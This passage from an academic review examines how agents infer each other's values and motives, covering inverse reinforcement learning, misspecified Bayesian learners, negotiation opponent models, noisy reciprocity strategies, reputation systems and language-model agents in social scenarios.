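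Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the *feasible reward set* as all the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour. In their example, an observer sees two hunters always hunt the stag together. The set includes rewards that make hunting the stag best whatever the other hunter does, and rewards under which it is also an equilibrium for one to hunt the stag and the other a hare. An observer could keep only the rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game, but usually sees just one equilibrium, and even one is very hard to compute in general.

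Their alternative assumes that players choose somewhat at random. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player picks better options more often and correctly expects the other to do the same. Each player therefore picks every option some of the time, and how often it picks each one reveals something about its payoffs. In their stag hunt, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares, and 0 otherwise. One hunter goes for the stag 78 per cent of the time and the other, who chooses less randomly, 89 per cent. An observer who knows how random each hunter is and that their payoffs are symmetric can work out from these frequencies that hunting the stag is worth about 3 more than hunting hares if the other hunter goes for the stag, and about 1 less if the other does not.

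This is enough to predict what each hunter will do, but not which outcome they would agree on. Suppose each hunter gets 10 for a hare and 9 for the stag when the other hunts a hare, instead of 1 and 0. The differences between its own options are the same as before, so it behaves the same way. But both hunters would now rather hunt hares than share a stag. An observer trying to broker a deal between them could easily recommend the wrong one.

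Without symmetric payoffs, the observer learns even less. A game with two players and two options each has eight payoffs, but observing how often each player chooses each option gives only two equations. Freihaut and Ramponi can recover payoffs up to a constant if the players' interests are wholly opposed and each player's action contributes separately to the payoff. But when interests are wholly opposed, conflict that leaves both players worse off cannot arise, so this result does not help in the cases where agents most need to understand each other.

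They also assume that randomness guarantees a single equilibrium. This is true for the amounts of randomness in their example, but if both hunters choose almost without error, the same stag hunt has one equilibrium in which they nearly always hunt the stag and another in which they nearly always hunt hares.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. The number of observations that Freihaut and Ramponi's method may need grows with the number of possible combinations of the agents' actions. If each agent has ten possible actions, there are 100 combinations for two agents and 100,000 for five.

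### When the true motive is not on the list

In Clifton's example, the proposer at least considers the responder's real motive. An observer that doesn't consider the real motive will settle on a wrong one, and may become more certain of it with every observation.

Suppose the second fisher considers only two kinds of neighbour, a greedy one that takes extra in 90 per cent of years and a moderate one that does so in 20 per cent. Its prior probability that the neighbour is greedy is 10 per cent. In fact the neighbour is moderate but takes extra whenever it hears that a poor season is coming, and lately it has heard this in seven years out of ten. Each large catch multiplies the odds that the neighbour is greedy by 4.5, and each small catch divides them by 8. After ten years with seven large catches, the second fisher is 89 per cent sure that its neighbour is greedy. After another ten such years,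 it is 99.8 per cent sure.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, develop a general theory of such learners. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and gives weight only to the hypotheses on its list that best fit the data. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the difference between the logarithm of an observation's true probability and the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gave it, averaged over what actually happens. The divergence is zero for a hypothesis that gets all the probabilities right and positive for any other. If the list includes the truth, and the data can single out one hypothesis, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

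Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It may never settle down, and their model assumes that players ignore how their actions affect the others' future moves. The theory also requires that at least one hypothesis on the list give each possible observation a positive probability. It therefore doesn't cover the fisher who was certain its neighbour was greedy and then saw that neighbour hold back.

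In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first test and then sees their results in a second. The results are pure luck, so students who do unusually well on the first test normally do worse on the second, and those who do unusually badly normally do better. The instructor does not know this and attributes the changes to her comments. She also dislikes criticising good results and praising bad ones, especially when they are far from the average.

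If the strength of this dislike is twice the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, her beliefs and behaviour eventually stabilise. She then believes that criticism improves the next result by about 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by about 1.43. She therefore criticises about 81 per cent of students, although only half are below average. Seeing more students would not change her beliefs, because their results would keep fitting the best explanation available to her.

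Her actions also affect what she sees, since she judges criticism only by the students she criticised. At the lake, the same effect makes errors about values worse. The second fisher's retaliation provokes a neighbour with stag hunt preferences into taking extra every year, so greed then fits the data better than it did before.

The second fisher could have noticed that greed explained the neighbour's behaviour poorly. A greedy neighbour would be expected to take extra in nine years out of ten, but this one did so in only seven. Bayesian updating does not flag such a misfit because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other. A designer could have an agent check separately whether its most probable hypothesis predicts well, and look for new ones if it doesn't.

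### Evidence that narrows the candidates

An observer can often learn more from a few well-chosen situations than from many similar ones. The woman who chose 4 points each may have been generous, or may have disliked having more than the stranger. In a game with a fixed total to divide, both motives always lead to the same choice, because each point she gives away also narrows the gap. But if she can either give them both 3 points or take 3 and give the stranger 5, a generous person gives the stranger 5, while someone who dislikes inequality chooses 3 each.

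*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur et al., 2020) measured how much such variety helps when simulated proposers play the ultimatum game with a pot of 1,000. Each proposer demands a weighted average of the amount that fits its own values and the amount it thinks is normal, which it works out from the demands that others have accepted or refused. A program then estimates both the values and the weight from the proposer's demands.

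Suppose a proposer demands 600 when the norm is 500. Its values may favor 600 and it may ignore the norm, or its values may favor 700 and it may weigh them equally with the norm. If the norm rises to 560, the proposer will still demand 600 in the first case but will demand 630 in the second. The program can therefore tell the two cases apart only if the norm changes.

After ten rounds, the program had narrowed its estimate to a single combination in 57.4 per cent of cases. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried two ways to raise this figure. In one, the program played the responder itself and chose its replies to shift the proposer's idea of what is normal. This raised the figure to 86.7 per cent but took about eight extra rounds. In the other, the program asked what the proposer would demand next if an earlier reply had been different. About two such questions raised the figure to 83.5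 per cent.

These figures are probably too optimistic for real people. The program had the exact formula the proposers used, and the proposers followed it without error. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it hard to imagine what they would have done after a different reply.

Emotions can provide evidence that actions do not. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot whose user drops a cup of coffee and looks upset. The user may care about the cup or about the coffee. If the user later drops an empty cup and doesn't mind, the robot can conclude that the user cared about the coffee. The paper proposes a formal logic for such reasoning but does not test it. The logic assumes that each emotion concerns only one value. Emotions are less reliable evidence in bargaining, since a responder who wants a reputation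 for toughness has a reason to look angry about a low offer.

An observer can also ask for reasons. De Font-Reaulx argues that this works because people's values are connected. For example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to be vaccinated, and she wants that because she doesn't want the flu. An observer that records only that vaccination is rewarding for her misses her wish to avoid the flu, which explains her choice.

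On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of a flu shot to Miriam equals the reduction in her expected harm from flu. Suppose flu would do her 100 units of harm and the shot cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The shot is then worth 15 units to her, but it would be worth nothing if she were already immune. An observer who knows why she wants the shot can predict this change without having seen her in that situation. The observer could also predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everybody values.

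The same approach would help Clifton's proposer, because modeling why the responder refuses lets the proposer predict what the responder will do when its reputation is not at stake.

De Font-Reaulx does not test the idea, which assumes that people's values fit together rationally. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must make. People may also give false reasons when their interests conflict with the observer's.

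### How well a large model recovered social motives

Stanley and colleagues tested their version of Bayesian inference on simulated players and on people. In the simulation, 945 pairs each played 24 rounds. One player chose between two allocations of points, and the other estimated how altruistic the chooser was. By the last round, the correlation between estimated and true altruism was 0.886. The estimates were less accurate when the choosers behaved more erratically.

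Next, 83 people predicted the choices of four programmed characters. One gave equal weight to both players' points, one was selfish, one was competitive, and one avoided points for itself. The Bayesian model with a fine grid of weights fit people's predictions best, with a total error of 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best of more than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few types. People therefore seem to treat motives as matters of degree rather than as a few fixed types.

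Other comparisons in the study are less informative. A model that never learned scored 10,684, and one that remembered only the last choice scored 12,058. Stanley and colleagues give the chance score as 13,272, but a model that always predicts 50 per cent should score only about 9,200 for 83 people with 160 predictions each, so both of these models did worse than a coin toss.

In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing for each other and predicting each other's choices. Points ranged from 1 to 5, which allows 625 games. Of the 526 formulas for social values, the one that fit best had seven parameters. Four are weights on one's own points, the other person's points, being behind ("envy") and being ahead ("guilt"). The other three describe how strongly people respond to larger amounts.

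To see how reliable such estimates are, Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 choosers with known values, let each play 60 games, and fitted the formulas to their choices:

| Number of parameters | Average correlation between true and recovered values |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.97 |
| **3** | 0.90 |
| **5** | 0.69 |
| **7** | 0.63 |
| **9** | 0.44 |

With seven parameters, the correlation was 0.86 for altruism, 0.83 for self-interest, 0.71 for envy, 0.60 for guilt, and 0.37 for the lowest of the other three. A longer list of possible motives is less likely to leave out the true one, but each motive is then harder to estimate from the same data. Even seven parameters may not capture everyone, since a different formula fitted 37 of the 73 students better.

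The students' first guesses about each other were partly wrong:

| Average weight on | In people's own choices | In their first guesses about others |
|---|---|---|
| **One's own points** | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| **The other's points** | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Being behind (envy)** | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| **Being ahead (guilt)** | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Participants rightly expected self-interest to dominate. But they also expected others to mind being behind and not mind being ahead, while the choices suggest the opposite. Their guesses had no clear relation to their own values, so there is no sign that they just assumed others shared those values. The averages are more reliable than the estimates for individuals, and a check with simulated data found little bias in the average for guilt (how much people mind being ahead).

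Stanley and colleagues also report that people weighted their own points about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure covers only the 30 students who had no negative weight on either. It is also an average of ratios, which a few very selfish people can push up. Among the same students, self-interest made up an average of about 76 per cent of the two weights combined, which is closer to a ratio of three to one.

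The students knew they might meet the same partner again, and Stanley and colleagues accept that this may have made them more cooperative. Some of what the formula counts as altruism may therefore be an attempt to build a reputation, the same ambiguity as in Clifton's example. Separating the two motives would require the students to also choose for strangers they knew they would never meet again.

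## Simulations with programmed and learning agents

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same encounter several times, giving an agent the other's true values in one run, a method for inferring them in another, and no model of them in a third. Comparing the runs shows how much accuracy helps in that setting. Most such studies measure payoffs, and few measure conflict.

### What a perfect opponent model adds in negotiation

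Negotiation programs often bargain over several issues at once, such as price and delivery date. Each program knows its own values but not its opponent's, which many programs estimate from the opponent's bids. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (2012), Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues took six of these methods from an annual competition and built each into the same bargaining programs. For comparison, they also ran the programs with the opponent's true values and with no opponent model.

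The programs used the model only to choose among bids that were about equally good for themselves. At each turn, a program set a target utility, listed the bids that would give it about that much, and made the one the model predicted its opponent would like best. Suppose a seller is equally happy with delivery in two weeks at a price of 100 or delivery tomorrow at a price of 110. If the seller knows that the buyer is in a hurry, it can please the buyer by proposing the second deal and be no worse off.

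With a deadline of three minutes, the results were:

| Opponent model | Average utility (0 to 1) | Average distance from the nearest efficient deal |
|---|---|---|
| **True values** | 0.7285 | 0.0007 |
| **Best learned model** | 0.7260 | 0.0017 |
| **No model** | 0.7125 | 0.0059 |
| **Worst learned model** | 0.7077 | 0.0071 |

Supplying the true values raised the average utility by 0.016, or about 2 per cent, and the best learned model achieved 84 per cent of that gain. The worst learned model was worse than having no model.

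The average gain was small, but it varied widely between opponents. A perfect model added 0.068 against one tough opponent and 0.040 against another that bid at random, but less than 0.009 against each of the other six. One of those six was also a tough bargainer, but it had a good opponent model of its own. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that it was already proposing deals that suited both sides, which left little for a second model to improve. If they are right, it may be enough for one negotiator to understand the other. But a single opponent is weak evidence, and perfect models also added little against some opponents that had no model.

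The gain also depended on what the two sides were negotiating about. In the three scenarios with fewer than 400 possible deals, a perfect model added only 0.001 on average, probably because a program could find the good deals without one. In a travel scenario with 188,160 possible deals, it added 0.041. Models also helped more where the typical deal was far from efficient. Because the travel scenario was very large and also full of inefficient deals, seven scenarios are too few to separate the effect of size from that of inefficiency.

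The best learned models counted how often an opponent offered each thing, on the assumption that it offers what it likes more often. Some also assumed that it rarely changes its position on issues it cares about. The two Bayesian models assumed that the opponent was conceding at a certain rate and interpreted each bid on that basis. Against the opponent that bid at random, the best counting model gained 0.039, while both Bayesian models did slightly worse than no model. The strategies the Bayesian models considered did not include the opponent's real one, so more bids made their estimates less accurate.

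Computing time also mattered. One counting model was so slow that its programs completed about 4,700 rounds before the deadline instead of about 7,300, and it gained little. When the clock stopped during each turn, this model was the best of the learned models.

Baarslag and colleagues do not report how often negotiations broke down, so the study does not show whether better models prevent conflict. The closest measure they report is the distance from a deal to the nearest efficient one, because an inefficient deal wastes something that at least one side could have had. By this measure, even programs that did not model their opponent wasted very little.

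### How coarse a model can be

Maintaining an accurate model of another agent's values takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers 66 possible models of another agent, and each includes 66 possible models of the first agent, it has 4,356 combinations to track. One more layer raises that to 287,496. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) look for distinctions an agent can drop without losing anything.

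Their example is a simulated school bully who is deciding whether to pick on a victim while another pupil looks on. His choice depends on how he expects the teacher to respond, but he does not know how much she cares about each of the three pupils. If the weights she gives them are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 66 possible sets of weights.

Pynadath and Marsella propose three tests for merging two models of the teacher:

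- *Behaviour equivalence* merges them if both teachers would act the same way in every situation the bully might face.
- *Utility equivalence* merges them if the bully would lose nothing by mistaking one for the other, even if they act differently.
- *Approximate utility equivalence* merges them if the mistake would cost the bully less than a chosen amount.

They applied the first test to 66 types of bully, who differed in how much they cared about power, approval and hurting the victim. Eight types needed only four models of the teacher, and the other 58 needed five. The teacher had seven possible responses to each of four situations, which makes 2,401 possible policies, but she used only eight of them across all 4,356 pairs of bully and teacher. Most of the others made no sense for her, such as punishing the bully for behaving well and ignoring him when he behaved badly.

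The lake gives an example of utility equivalence. With the stag hunt payoffs, the second fisher should hold back only if the probability that its neighbour does so is more than 75 per cent. If they fish together only once, the second fisher therefore needs only two models of its neighbour, one for probabilities above that threshold and one for the rest. It can treat a neighbour who holds back half the time the same as one who never does, because it should take extra in both cases.

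Merging models is safe only for the situations a designer has checked. For example, a designer who applied the first test only to ultimatum games with future dealings would merge Clifton's fairness and reputation models, but a proposer needs to tell them apart when there will be no future dealings. An agent that may face new situations should therefore keep more models than its current situations require.

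The first test also misses cases where an agent cares directly about what others think or feel. Pynadath and Marsella give the example of a teacher who would rather be liked than feared, even if her pupils behave equally well either way.

The teacher and the onlooker knew the bully's true values, and the bully had a list of possible teachers that included the right one, so the experiment does not test how well agents infer values. The study counts the models the bully needed and does not measure conflict.

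### A fixed model of human players

A designer can also guess the other side's values once and never update the guess. In *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013) tested an agent built this way on 240 people recruited online. Each person played four games in which they negotiated with the agent over territory and could lose troops in battle. The agent knew the odds of battle and the troop losses to expect, but the players did not. To keep the agent's model of the players simple, the designers had it assume that the players knew these too and, like the agent, cared only about territory and troops.

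In two of the games, the player made an offer, and the agent could accept it, reject it or attack. If the agent rejected it, the player could attack. In an attack, each side had a 9 per cent chance of winning all the territory, and the agent lost troops that it valued the same as 2 per cent of the territory. A side that valued troops the same way and held 28 per cent of the territory could expect 0.09 × 100 + 0.82 × 28 − 2, or about 30 per cent, from attacking once, so it should attack. A side that held 72 per cent could expect only about 66 per cent, so it should not attack.

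The agent therefore expected players who held 28 per cent to attack whenever it rejected their offer, but they attacked only 43 per cent of the time. The error did not hurt the agent, which averaged 76.5 per cent of the territory when it avoided a war and 57.7 per cent when it didn't. But an agent that knew how reluctant people were to attack could have held out for better offers.

In the other two games, a battle took place every round, and the player had a 30 per cent chance of winning it. The agent got less territory from players who more often acted against its expectations. In 145 of these games, the player accepted an offer that the agent would have refused in the player's position. These players got 22.2 per cent of the territory on average, compared with 22.5 per cent for the others, so they lost almost no territory by accepting a low offer. Accepting probably also saved troops on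 both sides, since each further round would have meant another battle.

Many players said afterwards that reaching an agreement mattered to them, but the agent's model left this value out. Pynadath and colleagues suggest adding it. They also suggest adding some caution about the odds of battle, because the players didn't know those odds, which could also explain why they gave up territory so easily.

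They conclude that many errors in the agent's model did no harm and that some even helped it. This is true for the agent's share of the territory, but any territory it gained was a loss for the player. Both sides lost troops in battle, so troop losses would have been a better measure of how damaging the conflict was, but the analysis leaves them out. In many games, players offered less than the agent's fixed minimum. The agent might have done better by accepting some of these offers than by relying on the outcome of the fighting.

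### Reading another's goal through one's own policy

An agent that has learned to pursue many different goals already has a model of how another agent might pursue them. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to develop *self other-modelling*, an early algorithm for agents that infer each other's goals as they play.

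Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess about the other's goal, and outputs a probability for each possible move. To choose a move, the agent uses the network in the normal way. To infer the other's goal, it does the following:

1. It puts itself in the other's place by feeding the network the other player's position.
2. It enters a guess about the other's goal where its own goal would normally go, and its own goal where the guess about the other would go.
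3. It compares the network's output with the move the other player actually made.
4. It adjusts the guess to make that move more probable, usually ten times for each move it sees.

Suppose the other player steps left. If the network would step left 60 per cent of the time when collecting blue coins, but only 20 per cent when collecting red or orange ones, the agent shifts its guess towards blue. When it next moves, it treats its best guess as certain, unlike the Bayesian observers described earlier, which allow for other possibilities.

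Raileanu and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small grid games. In the first, two agents collected coins of three colours. Each knew its own colour but not its partner's. Their shared reward was the sum of the squared numbers of coins collected in each agent's colour, minus the squared number collected in the third colour. An agent that was told its partner's colour collected that colour as often as its own. An agent that had to infer the colour collected fewer of its partner's coins than of its own, but clearly more than of the third colour. Agents without an explicit estimate of the goal could not distinguish their partner's colour from the third.

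Two of these less successful designs had learned to predict the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but this was not enough to work out which coins the partner wanted. An agent had to know the partner's goal to choose its own coins well, whereas the bully in the school example only needed to predict the teacher's behaviour.

In the second game, two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients, and only one could complete its recipe. Agents that inferred their opponent's goal won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents with no model of the opponent, but lost by a wide margin to agents given their opponent's true goal. In the third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to open a door for the other. Inference helped only slightly, partly because the agents took longer to work out their partner's goal.

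Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal before the end in about 60 to 80 per cent of cases. In the first two games, when they did, it was usually within the first five steps. The study compares supplied and inferred goals directly, which few others do, but it measures only rewards and wins. The recipe game is almost purely competitive, so a win there does not show that the agents avoided a damaging conflict.

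The algorithm relies on the other agent being similar to the agent using it. That was largely true in these games because the agents had learned the same tasks and received goals from the same short list. At the lake, the algorithm would lead the second fisher to mistake its neighbour's precaution for greed. The second fisher has not heard the forecast, and its own policy would take a large catch only if its goal were to catch as many fish as possible.

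This differs slightly from *egocentric projection*, filling in another's values from one's own position instead of from evidence about the other. The algorithm does use evidence about the other, but interprets it as if the other had the agent's own habits and information. In the second step, the agent also enters its own true goal, which assumes that the other already knows that goal. This is usually false at the start of a game. Raileanu and colleagues leave agents that differ from oneself to later work.

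### How one misread move becomes a feud

Agents can also respond to each other's moves without any model of values. The best-known rule of this kind is *tit for tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It did very well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it performs poorly when players make mistakes.

Suppose both fishers have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and follow tit for tat. In the second year, the second fisher wrongly thinks that the first overfished. The second fisher therefore overfishes in the third year, the first does so in the fourth, and they keep alternating. Each now gets 5 one year and 0 the next, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 4 they would get if neither overfished or the 3 they would get if both did every year. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and it may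 lead both fishers to stop overfishing or both to overfish permanently. If each fisher misreads 1 per cent of the other's moves, each holds back in only half of all years in the long run.

*Generous* tit for tat sometimes forgives a hostile move. If it does so 10 per cent of the time, a feud lasts for nine hostile moves on average, and the fishers hold back in about 92 per cent of years. If it forgives a third of the time, a feud lasts for two hostile moves on average, and they hold back in 98 per cent of years. But a selfish fisher who always takes extra can exploit this, getting 3 when its neighbour retaliates and 5 when the neighbour forgives. Once the neighbour forgives half the time, the selfish fisher does as well as it would from lasting peace.

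A fisher who follows *contrite* tit for tat accepts punishment after taking extra by accident, and holds back the next year even though its neighbour is retaliating. It retaliates only when it believes its neighbour took extra without a reason.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these repairs in tournaments where players sometimes made a different move from the one they had chosen. Generous tit for tat did very well against opponents designed for play without mistakes. Contrite tit for tat did even better when the other players had adapted to mistakes, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. A third rule, Pavlov, which repeats its move after a good payoff and changes it after a poor one, was less reliable. At the lake, for example, a permanent overfisher could exploit Pavlov every other year.

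The mistakes in these tournaments were accidents, so both players could see what had actually happened. Contrition doesn't help if one player has misread a move, as the following traces show:

| Year | Tit for tat, one misreading | Contrite, one accident | Contrite, one misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both hold back | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| **2** | Both hold back, but the second misreads this | First takes extra by accident | Both hold back, but the second misreads this |
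| **3** | Second takes extra | Second takes extra | Second takes extra |
| **4** | First takes extra | Both hold back | First takes extra |
| **5** | Second takes extra | Both hold back | Second takes extra |

In the last column, the second fisher thinks it was punishing an unprovoked attack, so it has nothing to be sorry for. The first fisher thinks the second attacked without reason, so it retaliates. Both are following a rule designed to end feuds, but they disagree about who started this one. Private misreadings cause the permanent traps in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model for a similar reason. Generosity works for both kinds of mistake because it doesn't require the players to agree on who was at fault.

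None of these rules uses a model of the other player's values, either supplied or inferred. The simulations measure payoffs, but low payoffs are a sign of conflict, because a feud between two such players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lowers their payoffs.

### Inferring whether the other cares

A player that remembers more than the last move can treat one hostile move as a possible mistake. *Evolving General Cooperation with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a player, the *Bayesian reciprocator*. It values another player's payoff as well as its own, but only to the extent that it believes the other is the same kind of agent. It judges what kind of agent the other is by comparing the other's choices with what different kinds of agents would do.

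A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this can stop a feud. Two reciprocators fish the lake, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs in fish. Each starts with a 70 per cent belief that the other is a reciprocator too, and otherwise thinks it is selfish. Each multiplies the other's payoff by this belief and adds it to its own. If it expects reciprocators to hold back and selfish fishers to take extra, it holds back itself as long as its belief is above about 58 per cent. Suppose moves look like their opposite 5 per cent of the time. An apparently restrained move then multiplies the odds that the other is a reciprocator by 19, and an apparently greedy one divides them by 19. In the first year, the second fisher misreads the first one's restraint:

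| Year | First fisher's belief in the other | First fisher's move | Second fisher's belief in the other | Second fisher's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70% | Holds back | 70% | Holds back |
| **2** | 98% | Holds back | 11% | Takes extra |
| **3** | 70% | Holds back | 70% | Holds back |
| **4** | 98% | Holds back | 98% | Holds back |

Because the first fisher saw restraint in the first year, it tolerates one large catch. Its continued restraint then restores the second fisher's trust. With tit for tat, the same misreading would have started a feud.

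The simplified version still fails if the second fisher misreads the first in each of the first two years. The first fisher then sees two large catches in a row, loses trust and starts to overfish too. It makes this mistake because it treats every large catch as a sign of selfishness and never considers that the second fisher may be a reciprocator who has lost trust. The agents in the full model can consider this possibility because they infer each other's beliefs as well as preferences.

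Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the full model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a stream of randomly generated games, no two alike. A rule such as tit for tat is of little use in the random games because it has no earlier move to copy. The reciprocators cooperated when they met the same partners repeatedly, and also when they met each partner only once but could watch how others behaved. In simulated evolution, where more successful strategies spread, they beat the older fixed rules and kept up cooperation across a wider range of games and error rates.

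The agents in this study infer one another's values, and the study measures both payoffs and cooperation. The results are good evidence that inferring values can be better than reacting to moves, but they don't show that inferred values are as good as supplied ones. A partner whose motives are not on the agents' list could also mislead them, as happened to the second fisher.

### When observers disagree about a refusal

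In larger groups, agents often judge others by how they treat third parties. Anna helps Ben if he has a good reputation, and observers then judge her by what she did. This system, known as *indirect reciprocity*, requires observers to judge why somebody refused to help. Anna may have refused because she is selfish or because she thought Ben did not deserve help.

Under one strict rule, called *stern judging*, it is good to help good people and to refuse bad ones, and bad to do the opposite. The rule works well if everybody agrees on who is good. But if Anna wrongly thinks Carl once refused to help a good person, she will refuse to help Carl. Ben thinks Carl is good, so he concludes that Anna is bad, although she followed the same rule he does. When Ben refuses to help Anna, people who still think well of her conclude that he is bad. In both cases, people attribute bad motives to someone who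 shares their values and disagrees with them only about one person.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated this problem in *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information*. They tested eight rules, including stern judging, that earlier research had found could all sustain cooperation if reputations were public. Each rule competed with agents who always helped and agents who never did. When observers formed their own opinions and sometimes misread what they saw, most of the rules were no longer stable. Even where a rule did spread, cooperation was much lower if errors were common.

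Stern judging does so badly because it makes small disagreements about reputation grow. If everybody follows the rule, an observer approves of a person's act only when the two agree about the recipient, and always when they do. Suppose 2 per cent of all opinions rate someone as bad, and people form their opinions independently. Two people then disagree about a third in about 4 per cent of cases, so the share of bad ratings doubles. Disagreement keeps growing until half of all ratings are bad, and people then refuse to help in half of all encounters.

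In *Evolution of Empathetic Moral Evaluation*, Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) examined a remedy they call *empathy*, which means judging an act by what the person who did it thought of the recipient. If Ben knew that Anna thought Carl was bad, he would see that she had followed the rule. They found that empathy increases cooperation by reducing unjustified refusals. Stern judging works best with a lot of empathy, while other rules work better without it. Empathy can also spread through a population when people copy successful behaviour.

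The calculation for stern judging can be extended to include empathy. Suppose that everybody follows the rule, 2 per cent of judgements come out the wrong way round, and each observer judges a person by a different, randomly chosen act:

| How often observers take the other's view | Encounters in which people help |
|---|---|
| **Never** | 50% |
| **A quarter of the time** | 65% |
| **Half of the time** | 88% |
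| **Three quarters of the time** | 96% |
| **Always** | 98% |

Taking the other person's view half of the time achieves most of the gain. But the model gives observers the other person's opinion of the recipient. Real observers would have to ask or guess, and a selfish person could always claim to have thought the recipient was bad.

The agents in both studies model each other only crudely, labelling everyone as good or bad based on what they see. Empathy adds a correct higher-order belief, which the modeller supplies. Both studies measure how often agents cooperate, which comes closer to measuring conflict than payoffs do, since everyone in these groups would be better off with mutual help than with mutual refusal.

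### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

Agents can also explain their actions to prevent such misjudgements. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates agents that do this with a system called Exanna. During a simulated pandemic, 200 agents decide whether to wear a mask when they meet someone at home, at the office, at a party, in a park or in a hospital. Half of them value only health and the other half only freedom, which here means following their own preference about masks.

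When two agents meet, each chooses whether to wear a mask and gives a reason. For example, an agent without a mask may say that there is no risk of infection and that it is meeting a colleague. The other agent adds these facts to its own beliefs and works out what it would have done. It accepts the reason if it would have made the same choice, and otherwise rejects it. Acceptance raises the first agent's payoff and rejection lowers it. Rejection by a family member lowers it four times as much as rejection by a stranger. The agents gradually learn which choices work best.

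Tzeng and colleagues compare three societies. In the first, agents share everything they know about the situation. In the second, they share the rule behind their decision. Exanna agents also share their rule, but leave out private facts that have no bearing on either side's values. Each society ran ten times for 30,000 steps, with these average results:

| | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
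|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons accepted** | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| **Payoff from choices and reactions** | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| **Private information withheld** | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |
| **Departure from own goals (0 to 1)** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The measure of conflict is the share of reasons that other agents accept. Tzeng and colleagues describe the improvement as a large effect. They use Glass's Δ, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the comparison group, and count values of 0.8 or more as large. They report 1.80 compared with sharing everything and 3.11 compared with sharing rules, but they give the same two values for the payoffs, which is probably a misprint. The rounded averages suggest values of roughly 1 and 2 for accepted reasons.

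These effect sizes are still large by the usual standard, but only because the results varied so little. The standard deviations for accepted reasons were 1 or 2 percentage points. Exanna agents had two more reasons accepted out of every hundred, while their gain in payoffs was more substantial.

Some of these gains may have come from agents giving way to others rather than from better explanations. Tzeng and colleagues observe that Exanna agents received more rejections at first and then learned to depart from their own goals. Only the Exanna society developed a norm in which agents who preferred not to wear a mask wore one at the office when they met a colleague. The difference in how far agents departed from their goals was statistically significant compared with the society that shared rules, but not compared with the one that shared everything.

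The comparison also does not test how much a correct model of another agent's values helps. Agents could see whether the other valued health or freedom, so they had only the facts of each situation to disclose, and they could not invent false reasons. Even so, they rejected about 40 per cent of the reasons they heard. An agent that cares only about freedom and one that cares only about health can understand each other's reasons perfectly and still disagree about masks.

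## Simulations with language-model agents

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. It can play a character or negotiate in ordinary language when instructed to in its *prompt*, the text it reads before responding. A designer can give such an agent a value model by adding a few lines to the prompt about what the other agent wants. Without those lines, the agent has to infer this from the conversation.

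### One writer or two agents

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested what this knowledge is worth. They used 90 social scenarios, such as haggling over an antique chair, in which two characters each have a private goal. A model played out the scenarios in three ways:

- One copy of the model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation.
- Two copies each played one character, and each knew only its own character's goal.
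- Two copies each played one character, and each also knew the other character's goal and secrets.

Each arrangement produced 450 conversations per model. Another model, GPT-4, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters had achieved their goals:

| | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Two agents, own goal only** | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| **Two agents, both goals known** | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| **One writer** | 8.44 | 8.40 |

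Telling the agents each other's goals closed about a third of the gap between them and the single writer for GPT-3.5, and almost nine tenths of it for Mixtral. Besides knowing both characters' goals, a single writer has the advantage of deciding what both characters do, so it never has to persuade one to agree with the other.

The effect also depended on the task. When two strangers at a party tried to find out whether they had a friend in common, agents that knew each other's goals did about as well as the single writer. But those goals included each character's list of friends, so the agents were given the answer as well as a model of the other's values. In bargaining over second-hand goods, agents that knew each other's target prices still did clearly worse than the single writer.

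The single writer ended 94 per cent of the bargaining scenarios in a sale, while agents that knew only their own goals did so in 30 per cent and often walked away. Some of the missed sales may have been conflicts that left both sides worse off, but we cannot tell how many, because a target price is not a reservation value (the worst price a side would accept). The single writer may also have made characters accept deals they should have refused.

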